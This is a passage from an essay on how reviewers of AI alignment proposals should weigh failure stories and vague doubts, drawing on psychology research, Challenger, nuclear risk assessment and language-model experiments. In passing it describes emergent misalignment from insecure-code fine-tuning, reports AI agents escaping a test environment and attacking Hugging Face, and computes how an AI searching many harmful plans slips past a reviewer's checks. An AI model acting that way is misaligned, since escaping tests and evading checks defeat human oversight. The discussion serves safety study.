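| Knew the result, listed nothing | 58% |
| Knew it, listed 2 ways it could have gone differently | 54% |
| Knew it, had to list 10 ways | 68% |

The last group wrote down nearly nine alternatives each and thought the actual result had been more likely than the students who wrote none did. That difference was statistically significant, but the small benefit of listing two was not. Students who found the task harder also tended to think the actual result had been more likely, with a correlation of 0.78.

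Schwarz and colleagues have evidence against another possible explanation of this, which is that the ninth way to win a war may be a bad one, and writing down bad ideas persuades people that there are no good ones. In one experiment, everyone listed five alternatives, and those who furrowed their brows while doing so, which creates a feeling of effort, showed more hindsight bias. In the assertiveness experiment, people who could blame their difficulty on background music rated themselves as more assertive the more examples they had recalled. In an experiment by Wänke, Bless and Biller, people who only read somebody else's list found long lists more persuasive than short ones, unlike the people who had written them, so the long lists can't have been as weak as this explanation requires.

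Sanna worked on many of the experiments about exams and alternative outcomes, and other researchers publicly questioned some of his later data in 2012, so independent evidence matters more than usual here. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) provides some, again using fault trees with missing branches. People who came up with more reasons for failure found the task harder and put less probability under "all other problems" than people who came up with fewer. This is perhaps the experiment closest to the worry about failure stories, because asking for more ways to fail led to a smaller catch-all. But it compares many reasons with few, so it doesn't show whether a reviewer would do better not to ask at all.

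The general effect has held up fairly well, though it is smaller than it first appeared. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2018), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, pooled 263 studies in which people listed few or many examples before making a judgment. They found a medium-sized effect on average and signs of publication bias, which could account for up to a third of it. Subjective ease explained only a third to a half of the effect, so something besides the feeling of difficulty is probably involved. The studies cover many kinds of judgment, though, and a reliable effect on how assertive people think they are is only indirect evidence of an effect on how safe they think a plan is.

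### Blaming one's own ignorance

A search can also be difficult because the person searching doesn't know enough. Sanna and Schwarz tested what happens when people accept this explanation. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias* (2003), participants had to think of either 4 or 12 other ways that the 2000 US presidential election or a college football game could have ended. Those asked for 12 showed more hindsight bias than those asked for 4, but the trend was reversed among people who attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge.

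Schwarz and colleagues report that the day before the election, participants predicted that Al Gore would win the popular vote by about 5 percentage points. (He won it narrowly but lost the presidency after five weeks of dispute.) The day after he conceded, they tried to remember what they had predicted. Those who listed nothing remembered predicting a lead of 0.6 points. Those who first listed 12 ways Gore could have won remembered the same figure, so in this case the long list had no effect.

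A third group also listed 12 ways, but the experimenters then told them that only people who knew politics well might be able to complete such a difficult task, and asked how much they knew about politics. These participants remembered predicting a lead of 7.5 points, but had predicted 4.7.

If this carries over to reviews, a critic who can't find a failure story should be told that the proposal may have a flaw he isn't equipped to see. That would be easy to do, but the third group overcorrected and seems to have stopped treating their difficulty as evidence about the election at all. A critic should treat a failed search as evidence about the proposal as well as about himself. If he always blames his own ignorance, he will never become more confident in a proposal, however long he searches.

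### When asking helps

People who defend the demand for failure stories have evidence too. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. For the first ten questions, participants simply chose an answer and gave the probability that it was right. For another ten, they did the same, but before choosing they wrote down every reason they could find for and against each answer.

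Without the reasons, the 68 participants in the analysis were 72 percent confident on average and right 63 percent of the time. With the reasons, they were 70 percent confident and right 67 percent of the time. Their overconfidence fell from 9 percentage points to 3 because they became less sure and chose better answers.

In a second experiment, 200 people chose an answer and then wrote only one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each. Writing a reason for the answer had no effect, presumably because people were already thinking of such reasons. Writing a reason against it brought their stated probabilities closer to how often they were right, though the fall in overconfidence, from 7 points to 5, was not statistically significant. Writing one of each had no significant effect. Koriat and colleagues conclude that working harder is unlikely to help much unless people look for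 reasons against their own view. For a reviewer who already likes a proposal, those reasons would be ways it could fail.

People found it hard to argue against their own answers, even when told to. Of the 66 who had to write a reason against their answer, 11 wrote only or mostly reasons for it. In the first experiment, confidence in each answer rose with the strength of the reasons for it but had almost no relation to the strength of the reasons against it. A reviewer could likewise hear several failure stories, become a little more cautious in general, and still decide which proposals to trust by how well the builders argue for them.

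Listing reasons against a view helps in one set of experiments and backfires in another, perhaps because only the second required a fixed number of reasons. Koriat and colleagues asked for all the reasons people could find, and people gave about three per question and stopped. Schwarz and colleagues think that people left to themselves usually stop searching before it feels difficult. Sanna's participants had to go on until they had ten or twelve, or gave up. If this difference explains the results, asking what could go wrong is useful, but insisting on more answers than people can easily supply may undo the benefit.

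A newer pair of experiments is consistent with this reading but adds little support. In *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023) had 112 online workers and 166 students read about psychological studies and explain how each might have come out differently. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that people who knew the real results would be biased towards them. They found little sign of this bias and speculated that explaining an alternative had removed it. Because every participant explained an alternative, the experiments had no control group to test that explanation.

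Studies of imagined failure also support asking for failure stories. In a premortem, the people planning a project imagine that it has already failed and explain why. In *Back to the Future*, Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) found that people give more reasons for an event when they treat it as certain to have happened. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked people to evaluate a university's plan for responding to a flu epidemic, and found that a premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than other ways of criticizing it, such as listing pros and cons.

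The premortem might also keep people from concluding that a project has no way to fail because they struggle to think of one. Someone who has to accept that the project failed must, during the exercise, attribute the difficulty to his own lack of ideas. A reviewer could use this by telling a critic "the system has failed, explain why" instead of asking whether he can see how it would fail. If the critic still has no explanation, the premortem doesn't settle what he will believe afterwards.

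Lower confidence isn't necessarily better, either, since the original confidence in the epidemic plan may have been justified. Slovic and colleagues warn that discussing an unlikely hazard can make it easier to imagine and so make it seem more likely, whatever the evidence. They give the example of leading recombinant DNA researchers, who raised the remote risk of contamination by new organisms and soon regretted it as public debate turned to increasingly frightening scenarios. The demand for failure stories could therefore make reviewers worry too much about a proposal when somebody tells a vivid story of how it fails, and too little when nobody can.

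### Experts and alignment reviewers

Most of these experiments used students, and their judgments about wars and exams may be a poor guide to how professional reviewers judge technical proposals. But expertise doesn't generally prevent overconfidence. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50 percent chance of containing the answer, and none of the ranges did.

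Experts seem to account for missing causes better than laypeople do, but still not well. The mechanics moved 41 percent of the missing probability to the catch-all, while the students with the same tree moved 16 percent. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject also made smaller errors, but they still made them. This is the result most likely to hold for alignment reviewers, who have to judge a much less familiar kind of failure than a car that won't start.

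The effect of difficulty is harder to predict. In the later experiments of the same paper, people who knew little went by how easy it felt to think of causes, while people who knew more went by the causes they thought of, which suggests experts are fairly safe. Difficulty did affect professionals in an experiment by Kadous, Krische and Sedor (2006), which Schwarz and colleagues describe. It gave market analysts a company's plans and asked for no ways, 2 ways or 12 ways the plans might fail. Thinking of 2 ways made the analysts' forecasts less optimistic. Trying to think of 12 cancelled that benefit but didn't leave them more optimistic than before.

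The two findings are compatible if having relevant cases to remember protects people from overconfidence. A mechanic has seen hundreds of cars that wouldn't start, while an analyst has never seen this company try this plan. Reviewers of alignment proposals know a lot about machine learning, but many proposals are for systems that don't exist yet, so nobody has seen those systems fail. In this respect the reviewers are probably closer to the analysts.

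Except for the readers in Wänke, Bless and Biller's study, the people who made the judgments in these experiments on difficulty had also done the searching. A builder who criticizes his own proposal and then decides whether to trust it is in the same position. A reviewer who relies on a separate critic doesn't feel the difficulty of his search, so a long list of failures should worry her more than a short one. She could still pick up his overconfidence if he reports that he searched hard and now thinks the proposal is sound. She would do better to ask him what he searched for and how, and then judge for herself how strongly his not finding a failure supports the proposal.

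None of the experiments tested reviewers of AI proposals, and none compared several brief reasons with one detailed story. Writing a complete failure story for a proposal that has survived years of criticism may feel as hard as thinking of a twelfth way to fail an exam, but that is a guess. Researchers could check it by giving reviewers old proposals they haven't seen before, some with flaws that are now known and some that have held up. One group would judge each proposal without listing anything, a second would first name a mechanism by which it could fail, and a third would first try to write a full failure story. If asking for a story causes overconfidence, the third group should trust the flawed proposals more than the first group does, particularly when they couldn't write a story.

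## How often the real failure was one nobody had named

An experiment like that could show whether asking for stories makes reviewers overconfident, but not what share of flaws is beyond the critics' imagination, because researchers can only use proposals whose flaws somebody has found. The 30 percent used for that share in the earlier calculations was a guess. A better figure might come from past failures of theories, rockets and reactors, since it ought to be possible to check how often somebody had named the failure beforehand.

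### Theories nobody had thought of

Philosophers of science have long worried about explanations nobody has thought of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* traces the worry back to John Stuart Mill, who wrote that a hypothesis isn't probably true just because it accounts for everything observed, since there are probably a thousand others that would do so too but that "our minds are unfitted to conceive." Pierre Duhem similarly argued that an experiment refuting the theory that light is a stream of particles doesn't prove that light is a wave, because it might be something nobody has thought of.

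Scientists often reason by elimination. They list the rival theories, refute all but one, and believe the one that is left. This only works if the list includes every serious rival. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), P. Kyle Stanford, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, argues that history shows the list has usually been incomplete. *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff, 2011) sets out his argument.

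Stanford's main examples are three nineteenth-century theorists of heredity. Charles Darwin thought that the features of parents directly cause similar features in their offspring, and didn't consider that both might have a common cause in the genetic material. Francis Galton didn't consider that the effect of one unit of heredity might depend on the others. August Weismann didn't think of a way for specialized cells to keep complete copies of an organism's hereditary information. Later biologists accepted all three overlooked ideas, which is how Stanford knows they were serious possibilities. He infers that today's best theories probably have serious rivals that nobody has thought of either.

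A reviewer who crosses failure stories off a list and concludes that the proposal is safe is also reasoning by elimination. Philosophers have their own version of the demand for a failure story. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of them won't give up a theory because of rivals that might exist. Philip Kitcher answers the worry with "give us a rival explanation, and we'll consider whether it is sufficiently serious". Kyle Stanford agrees that the mere possibility of a rival is no reason for doubt. But he thinks the track record of people in the same position is a reason, even though it doesn't supply the rival explanation Kitcher asks for.

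One common objection is that Stanford's examples are about individuals. Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith point out that a scientific community can find what each of its members misses. The three theorists worked within about 25 years of each other, when few people studied heredity, and other scientists found what they had missed fairly soon afterwards. Today's scientific communities are much larger and share information faster, so they may miss fewer serious rival theories.

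In *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, Stanford (2015) replies that scientific communities have also become more conservative. Gentleman scientists with private incomes could pursue whatever odd ideas they liked, but professionals need their colleagues' good opinion to keep their jobs and, since the Second World War, to win grants. Stanford cites an experiment in which referees were more likely to recommend publishing a paper that agreed with their own presumed views. In another, reviewers rated invented studies of conventional treatments higher than equally strong studies of unorthodox ones. He also mentions mathematical models in which scientists who share more information agree sooner, but more often settle on the wrong theory because they drop alternatives too quickly.

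None of this measures how many alternatives a modern community misses, so it doesn't establish Stanford's view that today's communities do worse than Darwin's. But it suggests that more critics are not always better. Ten critics who have read the same list of counterexamples may search less widely than ten who start without one. Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, argues that the chance of an unconceived rival depends crucially on how a community is organized and how long ago it accepted the theory. If so, a reviewer can't take a single figure for the unimaginable share from the history of science.

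Ruhmkorff objects instead that Stanford's sample is biased. He grants that individual scientists are bad at thinking of alternatives, but argues that this doesn't show there are alternatives left to find, just as people's failure to notice tigers doesn't show that there are always tigers. Stanford's cases are theories that later scientists replaced. Stanford can't include a current theory with no serious rivals, because nobody can prove that a theory has none. His cases are also successive theories about the same thing, so all but the latest were bound to turn out wrong. Ruhmkorff thinks this reduces the effective sample to one.

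This complaint matters less to a reviewer who only wants to know what share of flaws critics can't imagine, since she should be looking at flawed proposals anyway. But her sample of flawed proposals may be biased. Suppose again that 50 of 100 proposals are flawed, 15 of them in ways that critics can't imagine. If critics find the other 35 flaws, only those 15 flawed proposals are accepted. A historian who studies accepted proposals that later failed will find that nobody had imagined the failure in any of the 15 cases. He could conclude that critics never see the real flaw, although they caught 70 percent of the flaws. To get the right answer he would also have to count the 35 flaws that critics caught, but few people write histories of proposals that were quickly dropped.

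Stanford's theories had likewise beaten the rivals that people knew about. It isn't surprising that the theories that eventually replaced them were mostly new.

### Doubts short of proof

Official investigations of major accidents make it easier to find out what people had said beforehand. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. It broke apart because hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint. The forecast for the launch was about 26 degrees Fahrenheit, while the O-rings had been at 53 degrees in the coldest previous launch.

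Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, met the afternoon before the launch to discuss the forecast. One of them, Robert Ebeling, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that they were adamant about their concerns because "we were way below our data base". In a teleconference that evening, his colleague Roger Boisjoly showed NASA the evidence. Bench tests indicated that an O-ring might lose contact with the metal as the joint opened under pressure. If gas eroded its way past the first ring, the second was less likely to hold. Thiokol recommended against launching below 53 degrees.

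In an account published by the Online Ethics Center, Boisjoly recalls that NASA asked him several times to quantify his concerns. He said he couldn't, because he had no data beyond what he had already presented. Thiokol then asked for a five-minute break, which lasted about half an hour. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, testified to the Presidential Commission that the company returned and said its data on the effect of temperature were inconclusive and it therefore recommended a launch.

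That "therefore" is strange, because the data were inconclusive partly because no shuttle had launched in such cold, which could just as well have been a reason to wait. NASA's launch approval procedure started with contractors certifying in writing that their parts were ready to fly. By the end of the evening, the engineers instead had to show that their part was not ready, and Thiokol's side later explained that they could not prove it was unsafe to fly below 53 degrees.

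Something similar happened before the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. A piece of insulating foam hit the left wing during launch, and engineers assessing the damage wanted photographs of the shuttle in orbit. Managers saw no proof that the damage was serious and didn't pursue the photographs, which might have supplied that proof. The shuttle broke up on its way back. The board that investigated the accident noted that the engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, when normally someone has to prove that it is safe.

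Engineers had named the danger before both of these accidents, which people sometimes cite as failures of imagination. The Thiokol engineers had a mechanism claim and most of a failure story, in which the cold stiffens the rubber, the joint opens, the rings fail to follow it and hot gas gets out. They could easily have met a demand for a concrete story, but they had no probability to offer. They lost the argument because they were asked for numbers about conditions in which nobody had any data. A critic of a proposal for AI systems that don't exist yet is likely to be in the same position.

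The Challenger case also shows the danger of relying on a lack of reported problems. The officials at the top of the approval process didn't know about the engineers' objections, and the Presidential Commission found no mention of O-ring problems in several inches of paperwork from the readiness reviews. If those officials had taken the lack of reports as evidence of safety, they would have wrongly assumed that problems detected elsewhere in the organization would reach them.

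Nobody had named this failure when engineers first designed the shuttle's joint, but plenty of people had by 1986. Tests early in the shuttle program revealed what the Presidential Commission calls a "serious and unanticipated flaw" in the design. Thiokol did not accept what the tests implied, and NASA played down the problem as it grew. Any count of unimagined failures therefore has to set a date by which critics should have named the failure. For alignment, the natural choice is the last moment at which someone could still have stopped the deployment.

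### Gaps in a risk model

The first large plutonium reactor, at Hanford in Washington State, is a better example of a failure that really was missing from the list. It started up in September 1944, ran for some hours, and then gradually lost power until it shut down. The cause was xenon-135, a by-product of the nuclear reaction that absorbs neutrons far more strongly than the designers had allowed for. The physicist John Wheeler had considered in 1942 whether some by-product might poison a reactor in this way, but nobody had predicted that xenon would do it or how strong the effect would be. The engineers at DuPont had been cautious and built about a third more fuel channels than the physicists had asked for, and loading the extra channels overcame the xenon.

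Nuclear engineers now use the term *completeness uncertainty* for uncertainty about risks that are not in their model. A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of a reactor lists the sequences of events that could lead to an accident, such as damage to the core, and adds up their probabilities. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) divides completeness uncertainty into known and unknown gaps. Analysts may knowingly leave out earthquakes or accidents during shutdown because they have no good model or think the contribution is negligible. Other things are missing because nobody has recognized that they exist, or because experts can't agree on how to model them. Typical omissions include the effects of ageing and of how the plant's organization works.

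If a gap is known, the operator can extend the model or carry out a bounding analysis, which shows that even the worst credible outcome of whatever is missing would hardly change the total. The guidance defines a credible outcome as one that relevant experts could believe and that has a sound technical basis. A failure that no expert has thought of can't meet this definition, and Drouin and colleagues say that the method works only for known gaps. They leave unknown gaps to other methods, such as safety margins, and also recommend monitoring and correction once the plant is running.

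They don't try to estimate how large the unknown part is, and a margin makes that less necessary. The regulator's staff ask for less justification when a result is well below the limit, which they take to mean about ten times lower or more. If the calculated risk is exactly a tenth of the limit, the risks missing from the model could add up to nine times those in it before the total reached the limit. Someone still has to judge whether nine times is enough. At Hanford a margin of a third was enough, but the engineers couldn't have known that beforehand.

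The nuclear regulator can say "ten times lower" because it has a calculated risk to start from. Reviewers of alignment proposals usually have only a list of failure stories without probabilities.

### A surprise from insecure code

Machine learning has also produced a failure that surprised people. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models (trained them further on a small, specialized set of examples) to answer requests with code that contained security holes. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models learned to write insecure code but also began to behave in toxic and harmful ways on general prompts. This effect, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment, was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model specialized in programming.

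Their controls make it harder to see how a reviewer would have predicted this. Models trained on secure code showed no such effect, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the examples presented as educational. A critic looking only at the code could not have told which insecure-code training set would cause the effect, because the sets differed in what the request implied about why the assistant was writing the code.

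Before publication, the team reportedly showed other researchers a list of possible results that included the real ones, which the researchers found very surprising. This is good evidence that few people expected the failure, but weaker evidence about whether they could have imagined it, because the list already included it. Forgetting to include a failure, as the students did when they saw a fault tree with missing branches, is a different mistake from giving it a low probability, as a reviewer does when she has the right story on her list but dismisses it.

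Whether anyone had named a failure also depends on how it is described. Other researchers had already shown that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, but apparently almost nobody had named the more specific failure, that training a chatbot on bad code can make it malicious. A critic who named only the mechanism, that narrow training can change behavior elsewhere, would have been right about emergent misalignment without having imagined it.

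Other AI failures are much less surprising in kind. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, they did broadly what published threat models had long described, which was to escape a test environment and attack outside systems.

### Counting one-offs

Statisticians have a way of estimating how much a list leaves out without knowing what is missing. Alan Turing came up with it while breaking codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will be something new is the share of observations so far that are one-offs:

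P(next one is new) ≈ n₁ / N

where N is the number of observations and n₁ is the number of kinds that have turned up exactly once.

Suppose a reviewer has 50 reports of failures in a kind of AI system, and 10 of them describe a failure that appears in no other report. She should expect about a 20 percent chance that the next report will describe a failure she hasn't seen, because if any one of the 50 had arrived last, it would have described a new failure only if it was one of those 10. If every failure had appeared in at least two reports, she would have reason to think that her list of failures was nearly complete.

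With only 50 reports, this is a rough estimate, and the true chance could easily be 10 or 30 percent. It also doesn't measure how bad the new failure would be. Still, it would be much better than a guess if it applied to alignment proposals.

Deciding which failures count as the same is difficult. Suppose the 10 one-offs include an AI that tampers with a camera and an AI that replaces the diamond with a fake. If the reviewer files both under "the AI fools the sensors", they become one failure seen twice. If she can pair off all ten like this, her estimate falls from 20 percent to zero although she has learned nothing new. Stanford admitted that the possible alternatives to scientific theories are likewise hard or even impossible to separate sharply. A reviewer should at least fix her categories before counting, and make them about as broad as the patches the builder is likely to use. She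 can then count two failures as one if the same patch would prevent both.

The more serious problem is that the estimate assumes the next failure will come from the same source as the reports. Critics' reports are a sample of what critics think of, so 20 percent is the chance that the next *critic's report* will describe a new failure. If critics share blind spots, the next real failure is more likely than that to be new. Suppose again that critics can't imagine 30 percent of failures, and that the other 70 percent happen in roughly the proportions in which critics report them. The chance that the next real failure is missing from the list is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. The reviewer can estimate the 0.2 by counting critics' reports, but not the 0.3, which is the number the reviewer wanted.

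Reports of real failures in deployed systems avoid this bias, since a system can fail in a way that no critic imagined. But they cover only systems that people have already built. A reviewer can't learn much from them about a proposal for a far more capable system, and she wants to judge that proposal before the system starts failing.

The method also breaks down when something selects the failures. The AI in Christiano's camera example ends up carrying out plans that the evaluators don't recognize as bad. Suppose that 20 percent of harmful plans are of kinds missing from the reviewer's list, and that her checks catch everything on the list. If the AI picked a harmful plan at random, it would get past her one time in five. If it comes up with ten harmful plans independently and uses any that the checks would miss, it gets past her with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. With a hundred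 plans, it would almost always get past her.

The builder's fixes also change which failures remain. Once he has fixed every failure on the list, any further failure is a new one, so the chance that the next failure is new rises from 20 percent to 100. If the reports mirrored real failures and all of the fixes worked, the original 20 percent is now roughly the share of the original risk that remains.

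### AI critics

If reviews are limited by critics' imagination, reviewers might try using language models, which can write thousands of failure stories overnight. Whether this helps depends on how much the stories differ. In *HypoSpace*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested something similar by giving models small puzzles with many correct answers, all of which the researchers could list.

Chen and colleagues gave models three kinds of puzzle. In the first, a model was told which parts of a network changed when one part was disturbed, and had to propose networks that would behave that way. In the second, it was given the top view of a pile of blocks and had to propose arrangements that would match it. In the third, it was given a pattern of inherited traits and had to propose logical rules that would produce it. The researchers usually asked for as many answers as there were correct ones.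 They then measured how many of the answers were correct (validity), how many didn't repeat earlier answers (uniqueness), and what share of all the correct answers the model had found (recovery). Of these measures, recovery is the closest to a critic's coverage of possible failures.

| Model | Recovery, hardest networks | Recovery, hardest blocks | Recovery, hardest rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.2% | 98.8% | 48.0% |
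| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2% | 95.1% | 47.4% |
| Grok 4 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 36.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.1% | 48.7% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 14.3% | 14.1% |

The best models found nearly every answer to the first two kinds of puzzle, even at the hardest level, so language models can search widely. But on the hardest rule puzzles, every model found fewer than half of the answers. Drawing correct answers at random, with repeats allowed, would find about 63 percent in the same number of tries. GPT-5 did worse partly because about a third of its rules were wrong and partly because it repeated itself.

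On the hardest network puzzles, 73 percent of the answers from GPT-4o, the oldest model in the table, were correct, but it found only 7 percent of the correct networks because it kept proposing the same ones. A reviewer who checked its answers one at a time would have thought it was a good critic, and counting one-offs wouldn't have corrected her. Only 23 percent of its answers differed from the ones before, so at most 23 percent can have been one-offs, and the Good-Turing estimate of the chance of something new would have been 23 percent or less. That may well have been right for GPT-4o's next answer, but she still wouldn't have known that 93 percent of the correct networks were missing.

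These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well find more of the rules. A later version of *HypoSpace* reports the same pattern of correct but repetitive answers. It also finds that stratified decoding, which spreads a model's attempts over different parts of the space, partly helps. Using several different models might also help, since copies of one model share its blind spots, but Chen and colleagues tested each model separately.

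These results are harder to apply to alignment. Chen and colleagues didn't test people on the puzzles, so we can't tell whether AI critics search more widely than human ones. They also had to choose puzzles whose answers they could list in full, and nobody can list all the ways an alignment proposal might fail. A model that finds every network with six parts has searched a space that someone else defined. In Stanford's examples, Darwin and Galton failed because the right answer wasn't in the space they were searching. So I expect AI critics to be most useful against failures that human critics could have described with more time. How much they would reduce other failures is an open question.

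### Alarms that nobody remembers

Even a complete history of accidents would leave out most of what a reviewer needs to know about doubts. When investigators look for warnings after a disaster in a large organization, they often find one, but nobody looks for warnings when nothing goes wrong.

Suppose engineers raise a serious doubt before 20 out of 100 launches, and the only launch that fails is one of those 20. Investigators will find that someone had warned about the disaster, and the doubters will seem to have had good foresight, even though 19 of their 20 doubts came before safe flights. (Some of the 19 may still have been right, since a real 5 percent risk usually doesn't cause a failure.) The Challenger case shows a trace of this. After an O-ring was damaged on an earlier flight, NASA made the problem a formal constraint on launching, and the project manager waived that constraint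 six times in a row. Before January 1986, someone keeping score could have counted six false alarms.

People forget false alarms, which makes doubts look more reliable than they are. The estimate that nobody had named 30 percent of the failures could be wrong in either direction. It is too high if historians overlook flaws that critics caught in time, as with the 35 forgotten proposals. Hindsight could also make it too low, if people decide that a failure was foreseeable all along or credit a vague warning with having predicted it. Nobody knows which error is larger, so the estimate is still a guess.

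The best figures come from cases where someone listed every candidate at the start. Bernstein could count the cryptographic systems that broke late because NIST had published every candidate before the attacks began, although his count covers only flaws that somebody eventually found. Alignment researchers could collect similar figures if they registered proposals before review, recorded every story, mechanism claim and bare doubt that critics raised, including those that came to nothing, and checked years later which proposals had failed and how.

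## What is wrong with an unspecific doubt

Many builders would leave unspecific doubts out of such a register. A critic who says only that something will probably go wrong gives the builder nothing to fix, and could say the same about any other proposal. No test can prove him wrong, and if the proposal fails for a reason he never thought of, people may still credit him with predicting the failure.

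### Nothing to repair and nothing to rank

A builder who takes an unspecific doubt seriously has no reason to prefer one repair to another. If he starts again with a different proposal, the doubt applies equally to that one.

The critic can reply that he is talking to the reviewer, who doesn't have to repair anything. But she often has to choose between proposals, and a bare doubt is no help with that either. Suppose she thinks proposal A has a 30 percent chance of being flawed and proposal B a 60 percent chance. A critic expresses a bare doubt about both, and she knows that he is twice as likely to do this when a proposal is flawed as when it is sound. His doubt doubles the odds of a flaw in each, which raises A to 46 percent and B to 75. Both look worse, but A is still the better choice. This is true in general, because if the odds of a flaw are a and b, multiplying both by the same factor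 k leaves their ratio unchanged:

ka / kb = a / b

A mechanism claim can change the ranking because it may apply to only one of the proposals. If the critic names a process that threatens only A, and this multiplies A's original odds of failure by five, A's probability of failure rises to 68 percent and B, at 60 percent, becomes the better choice.

A bare doubt can still matter if the reviewer is free to reject both proposals. If she funds only proposals with less than a 40 percent chance of a flaw, A qualifies before she hears the doubt but not afterwards. This holds only if the critic is more likely to doubt flawed proposals than sound ones. If he doubts everything, k is 1 and she should ignore him. Rejecting both proposals could also go wrong in ways nobody has thought of, for instance if another company then deploys something worse.

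### Doubts that cost nothing

*POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism*, by the pseudonymous writer lc (2023), recommends that alignment researchers adopt computer security's blunt way of dealing with doubts that are easy to raise. POC stands for "proof of concept", a working demonstration of an attack, and GTFO is a rude way of telling someone to leave. A hacker gets no credit for arguing that a product has a flaw, however convincingly, until he demonstrates an attack, ideally on the product itself and at least on a toy program.

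The norm is a response to people forgetting false alarms. Nobody notices when a large company isn't attacked, so a vague prediction that companies will have security incidents looks good in retrospect. The safest way to gain a reputation for foresight is therefore to list everything that could go wrong and take credit for whatever does. Security researchers can also earn more when the danger seems greater, though lc doesn't accuse alignment researchers of exaggerating for money.

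But lc is almost as suspicious of detailed stories as of vague ones. Inexperienced hackers are bad at predicting what defenders will do, and can easily describe an attack that an average software engineer would believe but that doesn't work. One example is Rowhammer, which corrupts a computer's memory by exploiting a hardware weakness. According to lc, such attacks usually fail in practice because of small details that engineers at cloud companies have thought about and most security people don't know. Chess players call this sort of mistake "seeing ghosts", because a player who can't analyse a position imagines attacks that aren't there. In the terms used earlier, lc thinks stories have a high false alarm rate and asks for a demonstration to lower it, a standard that Christiano's camera story would not meet.

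lc illustrates the norm with an imaginary conversation in the 1980s. The developer of fingerd, a network program written in the language C, meets a partygoer who worries that C makes it easy for programmers to corrupt memory by accident, and that an attacker could use this to run his own code. The developer asks what the attack would look like. The partygoer guesses that a very long message might overwrite the program's instructions, so the developer promises to check message lengths and makes that part of memory read-only. Years later, an attack takes down most of the internet.

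In the second version, the developer demands a working exploit. The partygoer spends eight weeks looking for one, discovers that the original guess was wrong, and comes back with a sample program that sets aside 64 bytes for a password but doesn't check its length. A longer password can overwrite the address where the program continues, making it run code hidden in the password. The developer stops the computer from running code stored in that part of memory. The internet still goes down because the attacker finds a more sophisticated method, but lc thinks that the two people at least had a correct understanding of the problem to build on.

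The example also shows a drawback of asking for specifics. The partygoer's opening remark, that C lets programmers corrupt memory, was already a claim about a mechanism. It pointed towards the repair lc thinks they needed, changing the language or the compiler to make memory corruption impossible. They miss this repair in both conversations because they defend against a guess in the first and a demonstration in the second. A real exploit was more useful than an imagined one, but the partygoer's more general claim was a better guide to what to fix than either.

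Scoring critics on their predictions can also discourage empty doubts, without requiring anyone to produce a failure story. Suppose a critic has to attach a probability to each doubt, and his penalty is the square of his error. If 50 of 100 proposals are flawed and he gives every one a 90 percent chance of failing, his average penalty is 0.41. Someone who knows nothing about the individual proposals and says 50 percent every time would do better, with an average penalty of 0.25.

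### When it is fair to ask for proof

lc admits that a hacker's failure to find an exploit doesn't mean there isn't one. In a discussion on LessWrong, a web forum where many alignment researchers post, a commenter used this to separate two situations in which someone might demand a proof of concept.

- A critic tells a developer that his software has a particular vulnerability. The developer can fairly ask him to demonstrate it, because someone who knows about a specific flaw should be able to show how it works.
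- A developer claims to be more than 99.99999 percent sure that his software has no critical vulnerabilities of any kind. The critic says that this confidence is unwarranted, although he can't name the flaw. He may describe a possible vulnerability as an illustration, but he doesn't claim that it will be the real one.

In the second situation, breaking the illustration wouldn't answer the critic. The commenter added that the developer might still ask for a proof of concept, because "your code probably has vulnerabilities" is true but he already knows it.

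This suggests that how much a bare doubt matters depends on how confident the builder is in the proposal. Suppose the builder has considered only the failures on his list, and a reviewer thinks there is a separate 10 percent chance of a flaw that isn't on it.

| Builder's estimate that the proposal is sound | Estimate allowing for an unlisted flaw | Chance of a flaw rises from |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99999% | 90% | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10 |
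| 90% | 81% | 10% to 19% |
| 60% | 54% | 40% to 46% |

The builder in the first row is off by a factor of a million, and the reviewer can see this without knowing anything about the flaw. The builder in the last row has little reason to care.

Another commenter objected that the security critic has good grounds for his 10 percent, or whatever his figure is. Many people have claimed their software was secure, and attackers have usually proved them wrong, often almost immediately. Even the richest companies, with large teams of talented engineers, have to release security patches every month. AI has no comparable record of failed claims, so on this view the second situation doesn't apply to it yet, although it might in fifty years.

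One answer was that it's a bad plan to wait for years of experience with misaligned, highly capable AI before worrying about it. That may be true, but it is a reason for caution and doesn't supply the missing record. A better answer was that many other systems, including software, neural networks, rocket navigation and even prisons, have had errors nobody saw coming. People can then at least argue about how similar an alignment proposal is to these systems.

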